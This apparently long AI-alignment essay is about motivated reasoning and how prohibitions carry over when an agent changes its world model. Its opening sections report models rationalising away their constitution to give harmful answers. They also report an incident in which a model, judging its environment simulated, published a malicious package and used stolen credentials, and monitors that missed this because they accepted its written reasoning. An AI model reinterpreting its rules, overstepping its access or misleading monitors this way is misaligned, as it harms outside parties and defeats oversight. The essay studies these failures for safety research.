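Psychologists say people engage in *motivated reasoning* when they want a certain conclusion and so emphasise the reasons for it and play down those against it. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers look for something similar. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported it in models trained with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards some outputs over others. The paper also cautions that written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer.

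In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, in five settings. In one they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, and in the others for recommending risky or safe options, or immediate or delayed rewards. They then instructed it to follow a "constitution", a list of principles that conflicted with the training. As training went on, the model followed the constitution less often and increasingly twisted its principles to justify what it did. In one case it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so lead to social change.

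A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, matching the larger model's score exactly on 27 and to within a point on 46. The main set-up asked the smaller model for its preferred answer before it worked through most of the constitution, which makes rationalisation more likely. Without that step, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

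In that study, the rules appeared only in the model's instructions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained a constitution of five rules into gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One rule prohibited helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

The original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and they roughly caught up with the original by step 120. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but they still reached 65%. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference.

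By the end of training, the models with a constitution gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Part of the gap may exist because the constitution training had taught the models to consider their rules as they reasoned, which probably made them more likely to mention the rules. Even so, the reward changed what the models did, and they kept their rules by interpreting them more narrowly. The experiment used a single size of one model and an artificial reward.

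### A simulation in which nobody gets hurt

A model that calls a shiv a small weapon has reinterpreted its rule. Several real break-ins by Claude models come closer to an agent choosing its world model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) named motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind them. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September.

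In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise against a fictional company. It had been told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and it did. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Early on, it noticed signs of the real internet and reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay. Then it concluded that the internet was probably simulated and carried on. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

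Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1% of its steps. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the instructions gave the model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation and the copies lacked that context.

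The researchers also replayed the run with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

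So it was enough for the model that the simulation remained possible, even if it seemed unlikely. An agent with a very large tolerance for predictive error would behave in much the same way. The model may instead have been mostly indifferent to whether the target was real, with the simulation serving as an excuse that did little to cause its behaviour. The replays don't clearly show which reading is right. Momentum also mattered, since a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but 40% if it came three turns earlier.

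Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded them overall. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because the setting was simulated, which it was. A system trained mostly in simulations may expect to be in one. But the copies had the same training and recognised most of the evidence as real, so that expectation can't be the whole explanation.

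### Moral disengagement and the torture memo

People also find ways to keep a rule while doing what it forbids. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this *moral disengagement*. Some of the methods he described change only the words, as when soldiers call killing civilians "collateral damage". Others change what a person believes about the world, such as whether the victims are fully human or whether anybody was badly hurt. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, students set the strength of electric shocks that they thought other people would receive. Students who had overheard someone call those people animalistic chose stronger shocks than students who had overheard someone praise them.

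American law defines torture as an act intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering. A US Justice Department memo of August 2002, signed by Jay Bybee and largely drafted by John Yoo, interpreted "severe" narrowly. It argued that physical pain is severe only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, or even death. The comparison came from a law about medical emergencies and health benefits. On the day the memo was signed, Bybee's office also approved ten interrogation techniques, including waterboarding.

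The memo leaked in June 2004, and the department withdrew it that month. In December, Daniel Levin replaced it with a memo that rejected the comparison with organ failure. But he wrote in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standard.

Bybee and Yoo could redefine "torture" without changing their minds about what interrogators would do or what prisoners would feel. Anyone who read the memo could object by restating the word's ordinary meaning. An interrogator who became convinced that prisoners feel no pain could keep the ordinary definition and still conclude that he tortured nobody, so his critics would have to argue with him about the facts. If his world model had no concept of pain, he might not understand their objection.

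### Scoring models and reviewing reinterpretations

One remedy is to score world models on prediction alone. In the sales example, a selection process with no information about the value of the plans would choose A over B, because A's error is 4.0% and B's is 4.3%. Developers would also have to decide in advance how to break ties, perhaps in favour of the model that keeps the concepts used in the agent's rules.

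The selection could still be biased if the agent chooses which data to collect, since it might run only the tests on which B does well. The remedy is also hard to apply to a language model, because the same training shapes both its predictions and its choices, so it has no separate world model that developers could score.

Outside review doesn't require such a separation. The agent would have to keep following the old reading of a rule until someone who gains nothing from the change approved the new one. Bybee's office was a poor reviewer by this standard, because it belonged to the same government that wanted to use the techniques.

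Even an independent reviewer can be persuaded by a biased argument. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the written reasoning that the targets were simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Howe and Carroll found the same weakness in a small monitor, which approved a growing number of answers that it had correctly rejected without the reasoning. A larger monitor was fooled in at most two cases out of 60.

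Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though. In another incident, the monitor caught an internal research model only because it had written about the harm it was doing. So a reviewer should probably judge each act twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it.

Reviewers may also be able to detect motivated reasoning from the model's internal activity. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked for cases where the hint changed the answer. A classifier predicted these cases from the models' internal activity, before they had written any reasoning, about as well as a language model that read all the reasoning. But some of the hints were expert opinions, which can be a good reason to change an answer, so the classifier may detect influence in general and not only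 motivated reasoning.

Reducing what an agent loses by obeying the rule would also help. The internal research model had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic replayed the run and let the model end an impossible task without a penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing the target.

If B predicts better, neither prediction-only scoring nor review should stop the agent from adopting it. The reviewers then need a rule for deciding what the ban on deception forbids in a world model that doesn't include beliefs.

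## Rules for carrying a value over, tested on ants and humans

When a new world model doesn't include something people care about, someone has to decide what their concern now applies to. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that, by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y inherits X's value unless there is a particular reason against it. He meant this rule for values in general, and it may not work for prohibitions even if it works for goals.

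### If heat is moving particles

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world around them to be warm, and wouldn't be satisfied with an illusion of warmth. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members might despair, concluding that nothing is really hot and that fast particles only create an illusion of heat. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead conclude that a hot bath contains as much heat as it ever did, and that the heat is this motion. If they preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before, they should still prefer it.

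In his view, people who say "there is no such thing as heat" are combining the fact that heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of physics with the value judgment that only a basic ingredient is worth caring about, which no experiment could show. An agent makes the same judgment if it drops a ban on deception just because belief isn't a basic ingredient of its model.

Heat is an easy case because people can picture fast particles bumping into slow ones, or shaking a block of ice apart. Nobody can picture how a buyer's neurons add up to her belief that a car has low mileage. Yudkowsky thinks the default should still apply, even if following it feels like obeying an arbitrary instruction. As a check, he suggests asking what people would value if they had grown up knowing the facts and nobody had told them to panic.

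Yudkowsky then compares three agents. The first is confused. It still has warm feelings about heat, doesn't know what to do with them, and wants to resolve the tension. The second has lost all interest in heat and doesn't want that interest back. The third feels about disordered kinetic energy as the species used to feel about warmth. The second and third are both consistent, so, as Yudkowsky admits, the confused agent can't use its desire for coherence to choose which of them to become. He can only appeal to the feelings that agent already has, and argue that it makes little sense to end up caring about nothing. Humans also have some protection against choosing badly, because they can't rewrite their own minds. Someone who has decided that warmth is worthless still enjoys a fire and may change her mind.

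An artificial agent may not have that protection. If its rule only tests variables in its old model, the agent becomes indifferent as soon as it loses those variables, and it has no leftover feelings for an argument to appeal to. Its developers would therefore have to build in Yudkowsky's default before the shift.

Wei Dai doubts that a rescue is always possible. In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Dai points out that evolution built the human world model from assorted rules of thumb, so there may be no principled way to map everything people value onto particles. In practice, people keep their old picture of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and consult physics only where it improves a particular prediction. An agent could similarly predict with its new model and apply its rules in the old one. The rules would keep their meaning, but the agent would still need a map to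 translate its predictions into the old terms. Dai thinks the human approach would break down in a world of copied and merged minds.

### Going back behind a mistake

Suppose the species had also believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that caloric is what makes warmth good. If scientists then discovered that caloric doesn't exist, the closest real thing to it might be electricity, but it would be absurd to start valuing electricity for that reason. Yudkowsky instead proposes going back to the feelings about warmth that the species had before it adopted the theory, and applying the default to those.

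Yudkowsky also gives the example of a woman who thinks that "good" means "what God wants" and then comes to believe that there is no God. She could despair, look for the closest thing to a God and obey that, or go back to the moral feelings she had before she explained them by God's will. Each response is consistent, but he expects a confused person to find the last one the most convincing. The lawyers who wanted to treat stolen electricity as a theft of electrons looked for the closest match and missed what the owner had lost.

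There is less reason to go back if a moral theory doesn't depend on a factual mistake. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes that property should change hands only by consent. She is troubled to learn that property consists of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. But she can apply her theory to changing collections of atoms, because nothing she has learned undermines her reasons for it.

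Yudkowsky leaves open how many explicit moral theories are worth preserving. Discarding them all would remove many that are incoherent or cruel, but also the principle that all sapient beings have rights. Humans aren't born with that principle. They reached it partly through a belief that God had created all souls equal.

This is a serious problem for prohibitions, because people have often justified them with beliefs that others now reject. An agent that returned to an earlier value whenever it found a factual mistake might drop the ban on slavery after concluding that souls don't exist. An agent that goes back too far with a goal pursues something cruder than people wanted, but with a prohibition, somebody loses protection. It would be safer for the agent to report the mistake and keep obeying the rule until people decide what to do.

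### Chilli peppers and ghosts

Yudkowsky's default is harder to apply when one concept splits into two. Suppose the species had valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chilli pepper as a single thing. By default, the value carries over to both physical processes, but people might stop caring about one of them after learning how different they are.

Letting both new concepts inherit the value is risky when the value is a goal. An agent with the goal of making the world warmer might plant chillies everywhere if that were cheaper than heating houses. For a prohibition, it is usually the cautious choice. If a nursery forbids its staff to expose babies to heat, applying the rule to both stoves and chillies takes away a few of the staff's options but doesn't make any baby less safe. The default therefore suits prohibitions better than goals in this case, though a ban could come to forbid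 too much if its concept kept splitting and every piece inherited the ban.

When a concept turns out to refer to nothing, there is nothing to carry its value over to. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and asks what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts. Making her believe that they are happy wouldn't give her what she wants.

In his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski makes the example harder, because ghosts that don't exist can't be unhappy, which seems to leave the AI with nothing to do. He imagines a society in which nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and says that honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives matter because the ghosts want them. If these people learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep their values and drop only the explanations. They could drop everything they had explained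 by ghosts, which would leave them with things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they could try to work out which values they would have had anyway. Demski supposes that they wouldn't trust their own first reaction, so they would need philosophical help, and an AI shouldn't treat that reaction as showing what they really value.

If the agent's new model contains no ghosts, "Do not disturb the ghosts" applies to nothing, like the ban on offending the river god. "Do not lie, because lies upset the ghosts" has lost its reason, but "lie" still refers to the same acts. That rule still applies in the new model, so the agent should not drop it without asking. Of Demski's three reactions, keeping the values and dropping the explanations is the best to start with, because people can later repeal a ban they no longer want, but they can't undo the lies told in the meantime.

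### Applying the default to "do not deceive"

Suppose the agent that sells software has adopted a model that doesn't include beliefs, because that model really does predict better. An advert suggests that the program backs up customers' files, but it doesn't. In the new model, the advert puts customers into a state *s*, in which they buy the program and stop making their own copies. Customers who have tested a rival program that does make backups are in a similar state towards that program.

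In the agent's old model, these customers would have counted as believing that the program made backups. As far as anyone can tell, that belief consists of *s*, so *s* takes the belief's place in the rule. The agent may not put a customer into *s* to make a sale when the program makes no backups. The rival's seller may produce the corresponding state honestly, so the agent also has to check what the program does. A model that predicts what happens after a customer's disk fails should contain that information.

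If the developers had built a theory into their rule, the agent might have to consider the concern behind the rule. Suppose they had forbidden it to store a false sentence in a customer's memory, and brains then turned out not to store sentences. The closest match might be a customer's memory of the advert's exact words, but a rule about such memories would permit an advert that misled people with pictures alone. The developers wrote about sentences because they didn't want the agent to mislead customers, and *s* fits that concern much better.

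Suppose *s* turns out to be two states that usually occur together: one in which customers say that the program makes backups, and one in which they stop making their own copies. A picture of a bank vault produces only the second state, so customers who see it stop copying their files but, if asked, say they don't know whether the program makes backups. If the ban carries over to both states, the agent may not use the picture to produce the second. That may be too strict, but the developers can review the case and relax the rule. If the agent chose which state counted, it could choose the first and use the picture anyway.

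In this example, *s* is easy to find because the misleading plan depends on it. If a plan instead worked through thousands of small influences that people have no concepts for, it would be unclear what the ban should apply to.

### Humans who work for ants

People can't give examples of options that no human could have thought of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as ants themselves would understand it, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans. He assumes that each method of control works, and asks whether the ants would have reason to be pleased.

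In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they never study anything. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know why and carry on with their usual tasks.

In the second memoir, humans can do as they like, and they get deep satisfaction from killing an anteater near a colony. So they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, release them beside the colonies and spear them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants before they are speared. Conitzer contrasts this with the familiar story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, an outcome its makers could have foreseen. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

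A reward in the ants' own terms protects them from existing anteaters but gives humans a reason to create more. If humans were instead forbidden to bring an anteater near a colony, they would gain nothing by breeding anteaters, and releasing one there would break the rule. Old concepts are therefore safer in a prohibition than in a goal, but they still leave gaps, since humans could obey this rule and still pave over the colonies.

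### Only actions the ants can recognise

Three of the memoirs avoid anteater farms by limiting what humans may do. In the third, humans may study disease in their spare time, but they still act only as they did before. They identify a deadly fungus and watch the colonies collapse. In the fourth, they may only pass on information. They tell the ants where food and predators are, though this doesn't always save the ants, and they can't explain infection. Conitzer compares this to proposals for an AI that only answers questions.

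In the fifth memoir, humans may use their own theories to decide what to do, but they may take only actions that ants can recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, because ants understand an ant changing direction, but they can't develop an antifungal, because nothing in the ants' world resembles one. As a result, many colonies die.

This limit has an advantage over an ordinary prohibition, which rules out nothing once its concepts apply to nothing. An agent limited to recognisable actions may choose only from a permitted set *P*, so if the concepts that define *P* apply to nothing, *P* is empty and the agent stops. The ants would lose its help, but they would probably notice the loss, and they would be no worse off than if they had never had its help.

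The limit can still fail even when *P* has members. Conitzer notes that humans might steer ants towards anteaters so that they could kill the anteaters at the last moment. Each step would be recognisable, but the plan would not. Similarly, Hanna could recognise the letter from the company that wanted her orchard, but she couldn't have recognised that the company had chosen it from a thousand. A list of permitted actions therefore works best with a ban on choosing among them for certain purposes, and that ban needs its own concepts.

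The limit severely restricts an agent pursuing a goal, because it rules out every cure the ants couldn't have imagined. It makes more sense as a safeguard, especially if the agent can propose an unfamiliar action and wait for approval. But approval doesn't help if those who have to give it can't understand the proposal. Demski mentions Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that every bad plan has some objection that a person could understand and that would lead her to reject it. If true, this would make the problem less worrying. The ants couldn't understand a farm, but they might understand that more ants will get eaten. Such an objection needs concepts only for the harm, not for the method. It is less clear that people have concepts for every harm an advanced AI might do.

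### A sacred Ant Hill

In the sixth memoir, the Ant Hill is sacred. Humans may not change its structure or move the ants into space, but may otherwise do whatever they think best. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes. The ants know nothing about this. Conitzer thinks some people might accept such an arrangement, but finds it troubling that the whole universe would serve one species on one planet. He also thinks the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills.

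These two problems have different sources. The laboratories on Mars come from the goal of keeping the ants as safe as possible, since humans who were only forbidden to alter the Ant Hill could comply by leaving it alone. The other problem comes from the prohibition, which stops the ants from moving to another planet even if they would have liked it there. Treating certain things as sacred therefore suits a prohibition far better than a goal, provided that someone can lift the prohibition.

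Even a sacred concept needs interpreting. The humans in this memoir won't move the ants into space, but they hope one day to steer the Earth away from the ageing sun. They apparently don't count this as moving the Ant Hill, because it stays in the same place on the ground, though a physicist could just as well say that moving the Earth moves every hill on it.

### Guessing what the ants would want

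In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The narrator builds spaceships that carry ants at nearly the speed of light, so time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The council thinks the ants would probably like this, though its members disagreed. It has since moved on to questions about quantum physics.

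This method can approve an antifungal, unlike a list of recognisable actions. But the ants no longer control what happens to them. Conitzer also doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would hardly be ants. If the council settled on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for ants.

Proposals for AI often defer to idealised judgment in a similar way. Demski describes *coherent extrapolated volition*, which relies on what people would think if they were smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has been sympathetic to the view that people should value whatever idealised versions of themselves would value. But in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he argues that this view has problems of circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.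 He concludes that, without strong assumptions about the facts, it can't provide the authoritative standard some people hope for.

A doubtful guess does less damage when it guides a goal than when it lifts a prohibition. If the council is wrong about spaceships, some ants are taken on a strange journey. But if humans are forbidden to kill ants, and the council decides that fully informed ants would agree to die for science, the rule no longer protects them. The council is also made up entirely of humans, whom the rule restrains, so removing the protection should require the agreement of actual ants. This requirement would block some changes that would be good for the ants, because they can't agree to what they don't understand.

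### The case against any fixed encoding

All these rules assume that people can write down a value once and then carry it forward. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed encoding of values is enough to keep a highly capable, autonomous AI aligned. He combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and mercy may have no common scale on which to compare them.
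- An AI changes the world it works in, so that values encoded beforehand no longer fit.

Spizzirri calls the last of these the *extended frame problem*. The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, was how a reasoning system can determine what stays the same after an action. Spizzirri worries that the categories themselves change. Developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning it explains its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, and the training didn't distinguish between them. He thinks "consent" becomes ambiguous in a similar way once people approve whatever an assistant suggests because it has cultivated their trust. More data doesn't help if people still describe their preferences in the old vocabulary.

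He argues that the known remedies undermine one another. For instance, keeping a system's values separate and unranked doesn't help for long if the meaning of each value is changing. He accepts that this doesn't prove every fixed encoding must fail, and he thinks fixed rules are often adequate for tools that do a limited job under supervision.

The lack of a common scale is less of a problem for prohibitions than for goals, because an agent forbidden to deceive or coerce can usually obey both rules by declining to act, while an agent that pursues both liberty and mercy must constantly trade them off. The extended frame problem does affect prohibitions, but Spizzirri's examples may overstate it. A deliberately unfaithful explanation is a deception on the traditional definition, however clear it is. People knew about false friends who win an old man's trust to get into his will long before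 AI assistants existed. In both examples, the old concept seems to cover the new case, but a narrow encoding of it fails.

Spizzirri wants systems whose values, and the concepts used to interpret those values, keep developing through contact with people and with the consequences of the systems' actions. He says that retraining a system more often wouldn't achieve this, because its target would still be fixed between updates. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) have a related aim in *Concept Extrapolation*, where they argue that alignment requires AI systems to extend a concept safely from the context in which it was defined to more general ones.

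Open-ended revision of a prohibition would be dangerous if the agent's own activity drove it, because the agent could change the rule's meaning whenever the rule got in its way. Spizzirri acknowledges that someone could manipulate the process, and that it could settle on something other than moral values. Outside review of each change would reduce the danger.

### Whether alignment requires all of philosophy

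Conitzer concludes that aligning a superintelligent AI may be a *philosophy-complete* problem, meaning that doing it really well would require answers to every sensible question in philosophy. He adapts the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would provide solutions to all the others. One such question is whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent AI might discover what is right, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether we would accept the answer even then, if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity die out and fill the universe with lizards.

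The examples show that alignment depends on some hard philosophy, such as whether a person survives the teletransporter, which matters for a rule against killing. They don't show that alignment depends on all hard philosophy, and a prohibition probably requires less of it than a goal does. An agent that has to create the best possible future needs to know what is good, while an agent that must not kill Vera can refuse to scan her without knowing whether she would survive. But refusing can also cause harm, as the humans who withheld the antifungal discovered.

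Conitzer doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Computer scientists usually stop looking for a fast general solution once they learn a problem is NP-complete, but they still find methods that work reasonably well in practice. He also considers several ways in which our relation to AI might differ from ants' relation to us. AI might be only modestly better than us at everything, so that people could follow its decisions with enough effort and help. Conitzer doubts this, partly because humans evolved so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. He finds it more realistic that AI could be far ahead in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, while its general understanding remains within human reach. It might also understand nearly everything except what it is like to be human.

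If people can still follow an AI's reasoning, they can review how it interprets its rules themselves and don't need a council to guess what they would think. An AI without access to human experience would find a rule against causing suffering harder to apply than a rule against deception, since it could learn a good deal about false beliefs from what people say and do.

The analogy also understates how general human concepts are. The ants in the memoirs care about particular things, such as anteaters and hills. A merchant in 1700 could not have imagined a forged email, but his rule against deceiving people covers it. Some human prohibitions therefore already apply to methods nobody has thought of yet, although they may not apply to everything a superintelligent AI could do.

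An AI's concepts may not have to match ours exactly. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. He thinks the same could be true of AIs with alien motivations, but that it is extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations to stop an AI smarter than humans from seizing power. A prohibition faces a harder test than a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs, because an agent that searches thousands of plans for the most profitable one it is allowed to carry out is likely to find plans that its concept of deception wrongly permits.

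## Whether a concept can be guaranteed to survive translation

An agent can follow rules written in human concepts without sharing those concepts, as long as the concepts can be worked out from its own model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when such a translation is guaranteed to exist between two agents that make the same predictions.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob both predict two observations, X₁ and X₂, and they agree on the probability of every combination. Each uses a latent variable to explain how the observations are connected, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, but these variables may be different. Alice wants to be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, meaning that the value of his always determines the value of hers.

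Wentworth and Lorell's answer uses two conditions. A latent variable satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Their example is a die with an unknown bias. A run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it suggests that the die favours sixes. But if someone already knows the bias, the earlier rolls don't help them predict the next one.

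A latent variable satisfies *redundancy* if each observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, in a photograph of a bicycle, any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour.

The bias of the die isn't redundant over single rolls, since one roll reveals little about it. The colour of the bicycle may not mediate between two patches, since they can also have the same lighting. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes very close to satisfying both conditions. Measuring one chunk of the gas reveals the temperature of the rest, and once the temperature is known, the exact motion of the particles in one chunk doesn't help predict their motion in a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*.

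The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Suppose Alice can read her variable off X₁ alone and also off X₂ alone. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so her two readings are independent too. But the two readings are always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if neither of them varies. So fixing Bob's variable also fixes Alice's.

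For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's variable must still be a function of Bob's, so X₁ alone must determine it. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so X₂ alone must also determine Alice's variable. Her variable is therefore redundant, meaning that it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

The first half of the proof doesn't assume that Alice's variable mediates. A concept that can be read from each of two observations on its own is therefore safe from a change of model, even if it doesn't explain everything that connects them. With mediation, the concept also contains everything that can be read from each observation on its own, and any two natural latents over the same observations are equivalent.

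### Two thousand coin flips

Real concepts rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version and illustrate it with a coin. Carol considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same majority. After seeing only the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, roughly 6% of the possibilities.

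The theorem limits the uncertainty about the majority, for someone who knows the bias, to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Counting the redundancy errors for the two batches separately lowers the limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority with no error. So a model that describes the coin only by its bias still nearly determines which side came up more often, even though "majority" isn't one of its variables.

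### What the theorem leaves open

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared value and that they be independent given that value. People's heights and weights are related, for example, but neither measurement alone determines a third quantity that accounts for the relation.

Even when the theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, it doesn't identify the function or show that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time. Finding the function is a separate task, which De Blanc attempted by searching for a map between two corridors. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. An agent could have a model that determines whether a customer is deceived and still have no way to work out the answer from it.

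Nobody has shown that belief, coercion or harm meets the conditions. For belief, the two observations might be what a person says and what she does. The three people who heard the car dealer's misleading remark about the gearbox all buy the car. Ruth would say that the gearbox is sound, and she buys the car for that reason, so both observations are evidence of her belief. Ivan would say the same, but he would have bought the car anyway, so his purchase isn't evidence of what he believes. Nora says she doesn't know whether the gearbox is sound, and she buys the car because it might be.

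What people say is the better guide here, but a buyer who wants a discount may claim to doubt a gearbox she trusts. Suppose half of all buyers believe the gearbox is sound, and that their answers match their beliefs 95% of the time and their purchases do so 80% of the time. The answer leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the belief and the purchase leaves 0.72, for a total of 1.01 bits. The belief itself contains only 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. If both observations matched the belief 99% of the time, the total would be 0.16 bits, and any model that explained the connection between answers and purchases would have to contain most of the information about the belief.

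Larger bundles of evidence might reach that level, as 1,000 flips reveal far more than one. Everything Ruth says about the car in a month would probably show what she thinks of the gearbox, and so would everything she does with it. But more evidence wouldn't help with Mrs. T, who could say that President McKinley had been assassinated but not whether he was dead. Belief may therefore be close to redundant in ordinary cases, but not in cases where philosophers already doubted that there was a fact about what someone believed. Even a guarantee for belief would cover only part of a rule against deception, which also depends on who caused the belief and why.

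It seems harder to guarantee that harm, defined counterfactually, will survive translation. Qi and Xiong's simulation of patients showed that two causal models can make all the same predictions but imply different numbers of people harmed by a treatment. If observations can't determine the amount of harm, no single observation can reveal it, so it isn't redundant.

### A reporter that translates and one that guesses

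If a translation exists, developers might hope to train a system to find it. Christiano and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In a thought experiment, a network called the *predictor* forecasts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Developers train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is safe. They reward it for correct answers in situations that people can judge.

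Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* works out from the predictor's state whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* works out what the video will show and gives the answer a person would give after watching it. The two agree on every training example that people judge correctly. Their answers can differ when a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's state may represent the theft, since that helps it forecast later frames, and the direct translator would then report that the diamond is gone. The human simulator would still answer that it is safe.

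The training could favour the wrong reporter if simulating a person's judgment takes less computation than translating the predictor's state. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's state only to choose at random among the situations a human would consider possible given the video. Its answers would vary with the state without translating anything in it.

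Later experiments gave more encouraging results on easier versions of the problem. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors when, and only when, the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out the correct answer. They scored each probe on how well it ranked true statements above false ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in this score between prompts where the model was truthful and prompts where it wasn't. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75%.

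A different method, which looks for unusual internal activity, scored 0.95 at detecting the untruthful behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But Mallen and colleagues had introduced the errors themselves and knew the right answers. *MechELK* (2026), which tests a newer method on three open models, also scores it against known answers. These experiments can show that a probe carries over from easy questions to harder ones, but not whether it carries over to questions that nobody can check, and an agent with a new world model would raise many of those.

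### Whether networks converge

Translation would be easier if every capable system ended up with similar concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. It argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general systems have less room to differ. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations that were more alike.

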